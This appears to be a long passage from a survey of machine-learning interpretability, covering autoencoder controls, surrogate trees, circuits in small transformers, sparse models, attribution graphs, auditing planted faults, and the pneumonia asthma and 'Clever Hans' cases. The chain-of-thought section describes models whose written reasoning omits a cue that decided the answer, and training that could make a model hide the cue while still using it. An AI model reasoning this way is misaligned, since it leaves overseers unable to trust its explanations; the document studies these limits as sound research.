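Every score for a network's parts needs to be compared with the score from the same procedure on an untrained network. An untrained network has learned nothing, so its score must come from the data, the network's layout or the procedure itself.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original networks, on copies with random weights of the same average size and spread, and on the networks as they were before training. In another control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token with fresh random noise, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

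A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then judged whether highlighted tokens activated each feature. The score was the chance that it would rank a correct example above an incorrect one. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, while the noise control scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models than for the largest.

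This is probably because a random network still treats the same word in a similar way each time. If one of its directions responds only to "Tuesday", the description "the word Tuesday" predicts that direction's activations perfectly. The description is correct and easy to read, but it reveals nothing the network learned.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained networks the average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In random networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. The trained networks therefore contained more interesting features, but the usual score did not reflect this.

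Heap and colleagues mention earlier studies in which the control distinguished trained networks from random ones, including one where autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones, and they don't conclude that autoencoders fail on trained networks. An assessor should therefore run the control each time and report both scores. If the trained network scores 0.85 and the random one 0.82, the 0.85 describes how easy the features are to label, and at most the 0.03 difference is evidence that training produced them.

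Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version they allowed each feature's direction to move only slightly from its random starting point. This hardly affected the results:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
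| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The nearly random features also had sensible descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". But "nearly random" is slightly misleading, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8) and the encoder could learn freely. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6. When they froze the encoder's directions instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for their descriptions. The tests can therefore detect a severely restricted autoencoder, but they can't show that a good score comes from the right features.

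### Comparison with simple probes

If autoencoders do find the right features, those features should be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this by using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations that researchers train on labelled examples. The probes needed little compute and worked very well, and the autoencoders did worse. The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

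Another researcher objected that the field had chosen poor test cases, where there had never been much reason to expect that looking inside the network would help. A member of the team replied that the decision also rested on failed attempts at several other tasks, such as making a model forget specific knowledge.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and reached a similar result. Detectors built from autoencoder features sometimes won on individual data sets, but on average they did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. Adding them to a set of other methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called their results "substantially more negative" than their earlier published ones. The two projects share some authors, so they aren't fully independent.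 *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that examine a network's internals, also casts doubt on autoencoders as a way to locate variables that researchers already know a network uses.

These results matter less to the question of opacity than they might seem to. A probe requires someone to choose a concept in advance and label examples of it, whereas people use autoencoders partly to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for. A feature can also be easy to understand but a poor detector. The results do show that features with readable descriptions aren't necessarily useful in practice.

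### Patterns that a language model can put into words

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that finds labels without anyone having to guess them from a list of examples. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents this method, the "Jacobian lens". It measures the effect of internal activations on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, according to the summary in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026). (A Jacobian is a table of slopes, one for each pair of input and output.) If pushing the activations slightly in some direction makes "leash" and "bark" more likely later in the text, whatever the context, the lens would connect that direction with those words.

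The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the corresponding part of the language model as a reportable subset within a band of middle layers. They discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress, so their commentary isn't an independent replication.

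If the finding holds up, the lens can give readable labels to some of a language model's internal patterns. But on this account most of the processing lies outside the reportable part and would remain as opaque as before. The labels also describe what a pattern makes the model likely to say, but an engineer may need to know what inputs cause the pattern. The untrained-network control applies here as well, because a random network's activations also affect its outputs and the lens would attach words to them too. An assessor would have to check how much more sense the words make after training.

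### Parts of rival models

Every study in this section scored only neural networks, so the results can't show whether the parts of a tree ensemble are more readable. But the forced-choice test would be easy to adapt. A bank could take one of its 400 boosted trees and show people the nine loan applications whose scores that tree raises most and the nine for which it adds least. Participants would then pick which of two new applications the tree adds more to. They would do the same for the units of a network trained on the same records, and for the curves of an additive model.

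People would probably do very well with the curves, since each depends on one named variable. The trees are harder to predict. Since a boosted tree only corrects the errors of earlier trees, it might raise the score both for young applicants with small loans and for retired applicants with large ones. It would then be polysemantic in much the same way as a neuron.

The choice of part could decide the outcome. If the bank scored single tests such as "income above 30,000", the trees would score nearly perfectly, but so would trees with randomly chosen tests. The readability comes from the column names, as Wentworth argued about causal diagrams. A better control would be to shuffle the repayment column, retrain all the models and run the test again. An average score also doesn't depend on how many parts there are, so 73,728 clear features would score as well as twelve clear curves. A list of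 what the parts respond to also doesn't show how the model combines them.

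## Recovering the computation a network performs

An engineer may know what a hundred units respond to and still not know how the network gets from a photograph to the label "stop sign". To find out, researchers either build an interpretable model that imitates the network or analyze the network's own components.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that copies a network as a decision tree. Such a copy is called a surrogate. An ordinary tree algorithm learns from the true outcomes, such as whether each borrower repaid. TREPAN uses the network's outputs instead, so the tree learns to predict those outputs, including the network's mistakes.

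Ordinary decision-tree algorithms also have fewer records for choosing each test as the tree grows. If a bank has 2,000 records and every test splits them evenly, only 125 are left on each branch after four tests. TREPAN can generate more cases because the network produces an output for any input. It draws a random value for each input variable from the range in the training data, makes sure the case meets the conditions on the branch it is extending, and runs the case through the network to get the output. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test.

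To decide where to add the next test, TREPAN calculates for each end point

(share of cases that reach it) × (1 − fidelity there),

where fidelity is the share of cases on which tree and network agree. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one end point, where the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees 70% of the time. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN extends the second branch first. It leaves a branch alone once it is confident that nearly all the cases there get the same answer, and it stops altogether at a size limit that the user sets.

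TREPAN's tests can take the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold". The network for the rule 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 4 shows what this does to a tree's size, and how fidelity grows with size:

| Surrogate tree | Tests | Conditions listed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* only | 1 | 1 | 87.5% |
| *a*, then *b*, *c* and *d* if *a* is 1 | 4 | 4 | 93.75% |
| *a*, then *b*, *c* and *d* on both sides | 7 | 7 | 100% |
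| *a*, then "at least 1 of *b*, *c*, *d*" or "at least 3 of *b*, *c*, *d*" | 3 | 7 | 100% |

The first test gets 14 of the 16 inputs right, and getting each of the other two right takes three more tests. Using combined tests reduces the total to three, but a reader still has to take in seven conditions, so Craven and Shavlik counted both tests and conditions.

They tried TREPAN on four tasks with a limit of 15 tests. C4.5 is a standard algorithm that learned its trees directly from the data. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the agreement we would expect if the network and its copy made errors independently on a two-class task.

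| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 72% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 81% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 87% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84% |

The trees had between 9 and 12 tests on average and listed between 21 and 36 conditions. They were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, though the difference on the promoter task could be due to chance. For heart disease, the tree clearly copies this particular network. For promoters, the tree agrees with the network only about five points more often than an unrelated model of the same accuracy might, and it disagrees on one sequence in seven. A fidelity score therefore needs a baseline, and a good one is the agreement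 between the network and a tree trained without the network's outputs.

Craven and Shavlik warn that some networks may need very large trees for high fidelity. They tested only one size limit, so their results don't show how much a larger tree would have improved fidelity. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports that a TREPAN tree predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark as accurately as the network did. Matching accuracy on such noisy data is weak evidence of fidelity, since equally accurate models can still disagree on many cases.

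TREPAN also samples each variable separately, so it will query the network about 22-year-olds with 30 years of credit history and may use some of the tree's tests on them. Like any method that only queries a model, it can't reveal the mechanism, but it works just as well on a tree ensemble. A bank could extract a 15-test tree from its network and another from its 400 boosted trees. If the fidelity were 95% for one and 80% for the other, the bank would know which model is better approximated by a tree that a person can read.

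### How a network adds on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered an algorithm from a network's weights. They trained a small transformer (the type of network used for language models) to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 20 give 7. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly.

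The algorithm is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network first turns them into the angles 270° and 150°, which it represents by their cosines and sines. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5. It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

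sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for two o'clock. In the last step, the network scores each possible answer *c* as cos(*x* + *y* − 30°*c*), which it can calculate as a weighted sum of the two numbers above. The score is 1 for *c* = 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

With a single clock of 113 hours, neighbouring answers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network separates them by using several clocks at once, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places each time the number goes up by one. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number after it scores about −2. The clocks' scores all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel at other numbers.

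Part of the evidence is that this structure is visible in the weights and activations. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single clock. The stronger evidence comes from removing or replacing parts and measuring the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer more confidently:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
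| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Keep only the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines | 1.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Keep only the five clocks' frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than uniform guessing when the ten directions are removed. It does better than the original network when only those directions are kept. The parts that the account leaves out were therefore slightly harmful to performance, which is about as good a result as this kind of test can give.

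Looking inside the network also explained why its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly, which test scores alone couldn't do. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions did with only the five clocks. They found that the clocks had been forming for thousands of passes before the rise, while the memorised answers still dominated. Accuracy rose suddenly when training removed those memorised answers.

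This network bears on the dispute over whether opacity comes from the subject matter or from networks themselves. The rule "add and take the remainder" fits on one line, yet experts needed a great deal of manual work to find out how the network computes it, so the subject matter can't explain the difficulty. A decision tree would hardly be better, though. If each of its tests concerned only one of the two numbers, it would need a separate end point for each of the 12,769 pairs, because changing either number always changes the answer. A person could follow any single path without ever seeing a rule, and a tree trained on 30% of the pairs would have no basis for predicting the rest.

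It is unclear how far this success extends. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, calls the trigonometric method elegant but specific to modular addition. Researchers found that method partly because the mathematics for describing it already existed. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that an exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some have no known formula to look for.

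### Training a network with fewer connections

Training networks differently might make them less opaque. One attempt limited each weight to two or three possible values. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), networks trained this way on modular addition learned trigonometric algorithms similar to those of ordinary networks, and were if anything harder to read because of added noise.

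Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead limited the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually raised the share of zeros, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each unit can then read from and write to only a few others, which discourages spreading a concept over many units.

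To measure the result, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The program removed units and other nodes by freezing them at their average value, while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A circuit's size is its number of edges, the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes. The researchers took the geometric mean of the sizes across tasks so that one huge circuit wouldn't dominate the result. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100.

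The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. This is the closest thing to a measured comparison of opacity within one family of models, and it follows the rule that the models compared should perform equally well. It suggests that at least part of an ordinary network's opacity is unnecessary for its task.

However, the size of the gap depends on how edges are counted. When ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if most are weak, while a sparse model may have only a dozen. Gao and colleagues deleted nodes rather than individual edges, and they say deleting edges directly would be better. A reader might be able to ignore some of the extra edges in the dense circuits.

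The researchers also checked by hand whether the small circuits made sense. They chose three that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the text, an attention head, which copies information between positions, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to select the matching closing mark.

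Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is above a threshold. The researchers realized that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. When they tested long nested lists, the model and dense models of similar ability all printed too few brackets. Correctly predicting this previously unseen failure is stronger evidence for their account of the circuit than fitting known cases alone.

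A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models make sense on their own, and that the same is not true of dense models. If this result holds, sparse models have some of the decomposability that Lipton found in small linear models.

But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse networks will probably never match the abilities of the leading models.

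Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model and a set of "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment, with colons at the ends of lines, worked less well. They call these results preliminary.

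### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a method Anthropic developed for large models that already exist. The method replaces only the multi-layer perceptrons (the layers of ordinary units) with a more readable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to form a "replacement model". The transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to predict what the original layers would output. Most of its features are inactive on any given text, so a researcher has far fewer to consider.

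The researchers then run a single prompt and draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. The other nodes are the input tokens and "error nodes", according to PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation of an open tool for drawing these graphs. Suppose the original layers raise the score of the word "Texas" by 2.0 on some prompt, and the active features account for 1.7. An error node supplies the missing 0.3, so the graph's total matches that of the original layers, but the 0.3 remains unexplained.

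To check a graph, researchers change a feature and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. If the graph shows the answer "Texas" depending on a feature for Dallas, switching that feature off should make "Texas" less likely. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. In one case Willison highlights in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits. Researchers could not have learned this from the outputs alone, because a model with a separate mechanism for each language could give the same answers.

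The replacement model is a surrogate, like a TREPAN tree, so its fidelity matters too. It may reach the right answer by a different route from the original. Gao and colleagues make this criticism of methods that first find features and then look for circuits among them, because the circuits may partly reflect the researcher's choice of features. They also object that attribution graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the general connections between features are noisy, so researchers can interpret them clearly only for one prompt at a time. A graph is therefore more like one applicant's path through a decision tree than the whole tree.

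### Several accounts of the same network

Even in a tiny network, more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour. Let *s* = 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* + *d*, and take a network that answers "yes" whenever

ReLU(*s* − 3) + ReLU(2*s* − 6) > 0.

Both units are positive for exactly the same inputs. A researcher who deletes the first unit finds that all sixteen answers stay the same and concludes that the second unit produces them. Another researcher deletes the second unit and concludes that the first produces them. Each has found a circuit that is sufficient but not necessary.

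Gao and colleagues guard against this with two tests. They delete everything outside the circuit to see whether the network can still do the task, and then delete only the circuit to see whether it no longer can. In the example, the second test would reveal the backup unit.

One unit's computation can also have several descriptions. Someone could describe ReLU(*s* − 3) as a weighted vote, or as a check for "*a* and at least one other, or all the others". Both descriptions predict every answer correctly, but only the weighted vote predicts the effect of changing the constant from −3 to −2, which, as before, switches *b* with *c* to "yes" but not *c* with *d*. Interventions inside a network can therefore rule out descriptions that no test of its outputs could, but more than one description may still pass every intervention.

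How much this matters depends on the goal. An engineer who only wants to predict failures can use any account that predicts them, but one who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know about the backup unit, or the behaviour will persist. Networks are at a disadvantage here compared with decision trees. A tree can have several sufficient reasons for one decision, but its steps are written out, so nobody has to guess how it reached its output.

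### The cost of searching for circuits

Finding the smallest circuit in a network of 1,000 units by brute force could mean checking 2<sup>1000</sup> sets of units. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied ordinary layered networks and proved that, under the usual assumptions about hard problems, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest circuit in every such network. Deciding whether a circuit of a given size can reproduce the output for one input is NP-complete. For all inputs it is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete, the same class as finding the smallest sufficient reason in a network. The problem remains hard even if the number of layers is limited or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

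They also found useful problems that a program can solve quickly. One is finding a sufficient circuit and a single unit that it can't do without. A program can delete the 1,000 units in some fixed order. The network works with no units deleted and presumably fails with all of them deleted, so at some point deleting one more unit breaks it. The program can find such a point in about ten runs by repeatedly halving the range. The units left just before the network breaks form a sufficient circuit, which may contain hundreds of unnecessary units, but the researcher knows one unit that it needs.

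Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why automatic methods have had mixed success. One popular method removes components one at a time as long as the behaviour hardly changes. It is fast, so it can't be solving the hard problem in general, and it often finds a circuit of this looser kind. The difference between one input and all inputs may also explain why a circuit can match the network on one set of test cases but fail on others.

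The same limits apply to the circuits in the sparse models. The search program used by Gao and colleagues was not guaranteed to find the smallest circuits, and it left some nodes that the researchers removed by hand. If the program does worse on dense networks than on sparse ones, it accounts for part of the 16-fold gap.

With boosted trees, it is easy to find the smallest set that would approve a particular applicant on its own. The trees' scores add up, so if the largest single score is above the threshold, that one tree is enough. This is harder in a network, where each layer works on the output of the one before, so removing a unit changes what the later units receive. But the answer for trees is nearly worthless, because it leaves out the other 399 trees.

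Adolfi and colleagues don't want their results to "paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Trained networks might be easier to search than the worst case, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Other researchers are working on the guarantees that fast methods lack. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, aims to discover circuits automatically and provide proofs for the results.

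A more immediate limit is that full accounts exist mainly for small models and simple tasks. The clock network has one layer and performs one task. The three circuits that Gao and colleagues explained cover a tiny part of what their models do, and even in those models a circuit can have many connections to the rest of the network. The nodes that count brackets have 283 such connections, compared with 41 for the nodes that close strings. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance.

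Some researchers hope that large and small models share recurring patterns, so that studying small ones shows what to look for in large ones. They also suggest explaining only the behaviours that matter most, such as deception, instead of a whole model. But they accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, better tools would produce accurate circuits that nobody could follow, and the difficulty would come from the task itself.

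### Reasoning that the model writes down

Language models offer another route, which tree ensembles and image classifiers lack. Many can write out steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so the text, unlike a post-hoc explanation, can be part of the computation.

A language model's written reasoning can also fail to describe how it reached its answer. The model does a great deal of arithmetic for every word, and none of it appears in the text. Suppose a language model added hours with sines and cosines inside its layers, as the clock network does, but wrote "9 plus 5 is 14, and 14 minus 12 is 2". Every written step would be correct, but a reader who took those steps as the model's method would be wrong.

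An assessor can test whether a model relies on the text it has written by editing that text. For example, if the model has written that 17 × 24 = 408, the assessor can change 408 to 418. If the model relies on the text, its final answer should change. If the answer stays the same, the model either computed it without using the edited text or corrected the error, and what it writes after the edit may show which.

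Another test checks whether the model's written explanations omit something that influenced its answers. The assessor asks 500 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a note claiming that a wrong option is correct. Suppose the model switches to that option in 100 cases, and repeating the questions without the note shows that about 10 of those switches would have happened by chance. The note then caused about 90 switches. If only 30 of the 100 explanations mention the note, most of them omit something that decided the answer. A person reading those explanations would find them clear but still not know why the model chose that option.

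A good score on one model doesn't carry over to the next. If developers train a model to avoid reasoning that looks bad, the model may stop mentioning the note but keep using it. The assessor would then see cleaner text but learn less from it. Reading the text takes far less work than tracing a circuit, so it is a sensible place to start, but an engineer who needs to be sure of the cause still has to intervene inside the network.

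## Testing whether faults can be found

A practical way to assess a model's opacity is to test whether auditors can find its faults. A bank's auditors need to notice when a network approves loans for a bad reason, though they may never need to know which circuit approves them. If the assessor already knows what is wrong with the model, an auditor's answer can be marked right or wrong without first agreeing on what makes a part readable. The same test works for a network, a tree ensemble or a linear model.

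### Designing the test

The assessor first needs a model with a known fault, and can create one by planting the fault. For example, a bank could mark every past loan that someone applied for on a Sunday as repaid, then train a model on the altered records. The model should learn that Sunday applications are safe. The assessor has to confirm this by changing the day on real applications to Sunday and checking that the predicted risk falls, since nobody can find a fault that the model never learned. The assessor can instead take a real model in which someone has already discovered a fault and give it to people who haven't heard about it.

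Different groups of auditors then search with different access. One group might only submit applications and see the decisions, while another also has the weights and software for examining them. A third might have the training records, but the assessor should interpret its results carefully, because an auditor could notice from the records alone that every Sunday loan was repaid. That discovery would be no evidence about how opaque the model is.

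Some of the models should have no planted fault, and the auditors shouldn't know which. Suppose they report a fault in 80% of the faulty models and 30% of the clean ones, and that 5% of the models banks use are faulty. Out of 1,000 such models, they would report 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 285 of the 950 clean ones, so only about 12% of their reports would be correct. Auditors who have to name the fault are less likely to be right by luck, as long as the assessor limits the number of guesses. The assessor should also record the hours each search takes, because auditors can have the same success rate on two models even if one takes an afternoon to audit and the other three months.

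### The asthma rule

The best-known real case comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a program that learns if-then rules learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

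Suppose 11% of all patients die. Asthmatic patients receive intensive care, and 5% of them die, but 20% would die without that care. A model trained on the records learns the 5% rate and so predicts that asthmatic patients are at lower risk than average. If a hospital used that model to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would lose intensive care, and 20% of them would die.

The project's researchers knew that their data could mislead them in this way. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models trained on records of hospital patients only. They stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support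 Models*, gave a similar warning about the rule learner. Asthma is a case where the assumption fails, but it took a readable rule to draw attention to these particular patients. (Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among their inputs but don't print the rule, so the story rests on the later account by Caruana, who had worked on the project.)

Testing the models on held-out records would not have exposed the problem, because the same pattern appears in those records. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model gains accuracy on the test set by reproducing such patterns. Correcting the fault could even lower the model's score.

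The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks must have too. The team knew several ways to repair that, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but it worried more about similar patterns that nobody had thought of. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

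The claim that the networks had learned the asthma pattern is an inference. In a talk two years after the paper, Caruana (2017) said only that they "probably" had. Switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and running the network again would have been an easy check. To someone with a computer, the network was therefore hardly more opaque than the rules on the question of whether asthma lowers the predicted risk. But the team wanted to know whether the network had learned any dangerous pattern at all. A program could test each of the 46 input variables separately and then all 1,035 pairs, but there are also 15,180 groups of three, and a doctor would have to judge which results made no medical sense.

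### An additive model of the same patients

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from the same 14,199 patients that Cooper and colleagues had used in 1997. The model had 46 curves and 10 terms for pairs of variables. Its plot for asthma again showed asthma lowering the risk. A doctor could delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without retraining the rest of the model.

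The plots also exposed things that nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Hospitals had apparently treated all rates in that range as normal and recorded them as zero.

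The rule learner had missed some of these patterns. It learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers in the 1990s didn't know there was a problem with either, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A readable model can therefore reveal a fault that a network probably shares, but even reading all of it can't show that the network has no others.

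The accuracy figures come from two sets of patients. Caruana and colleagues mention a score of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one of them. The score is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures match those of Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, where the bad outcome could be death, a severe complication or certain emergencies requiring intensive care. The other set covers deaths in hospital:

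| Model | Severe outcomes, 686 test patients | Deaths, 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.863 | – |
| Simple Bayes | 0.854 | – |
| Rules | 0.851 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Random forest | – | 0.846 |
| Boosting | – | 0.849 |
| Additive model with pairs | – | 0.857 |

The rules and simple Bayes (which combines the evidence from each variable as if the variables were independent) were not significantly worse than the network, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 overstates the network's advantage over readable models. Logistic regression also did unusually badly on this data set. Its score fell from 0.829 when trained on 800 patients to 0.774 with all 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables. In the 1997 comparison, the models were closer still. Among the 30% of patients rated safest by each model, fewer than 1.5% died.

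Caruana and colleagues didn't include a new network in their comparison. They say the old network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the deaths data. The additive model beat logistic regression by 0.014, so it probably came close to the network.

Even in the additive model, the asthma plot shows only part of how asthma affects predicted risk, because another variable counts a patient's diseases, including asthma. The experts who found these faults also already knew about asthma. A busy doctor might not do as well, since people in the apartment-price experiments who saw a linear model's weights were worse at correcting its bad prediction than people who didn't.

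Size also affects whether faults can be found. The same paper describes an additive model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 input variables and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined only the strongest terms for three patients, so they could easily have missed a fault that affected a few hundred others.

The pneumonia case also shows that an assessor has to specify what the model is for before calling something a fault. Caruana considers the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to predict how patients will fare under usual care. It needs repair only if doctors use it to decide on treatment.

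### Horses, aeroplanes and an automated search

Machine learning researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that rely on an unintended cue, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains. Hans was a horse in the early 20th century who seemed to understand human language, until an investigation found that he was reading the facial expressions of the people asking the questions.

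In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers that recognised horses and several other classes in photographs very accurately. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image as a list of statistics. For each photograph, they produced a heatmap by giving every pixel a score, with the scores adding up to the classifier's output.

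The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this in a data set of 9,963 images. The researchers confirmed the fault by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" output but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

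The model that relied on the horse tag was not a neural network, though people often cite the case as an example of what can go wrong inside one. The neural network trained on the same photographs did not rely on the tag.

The researchers also wrote a program that sorts heatmaps into groups of similar ones. For horses, it found four groups in the Fisher vector model's heatmaps. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. A person still has to decide whether each group makes sense, but checking four groups is much faster than checking hundreds of heatmaps.

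The program then found a fault in the network. To make photographs square, the researchers had added padding at the edges, and in aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. The network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how they added the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the fault.

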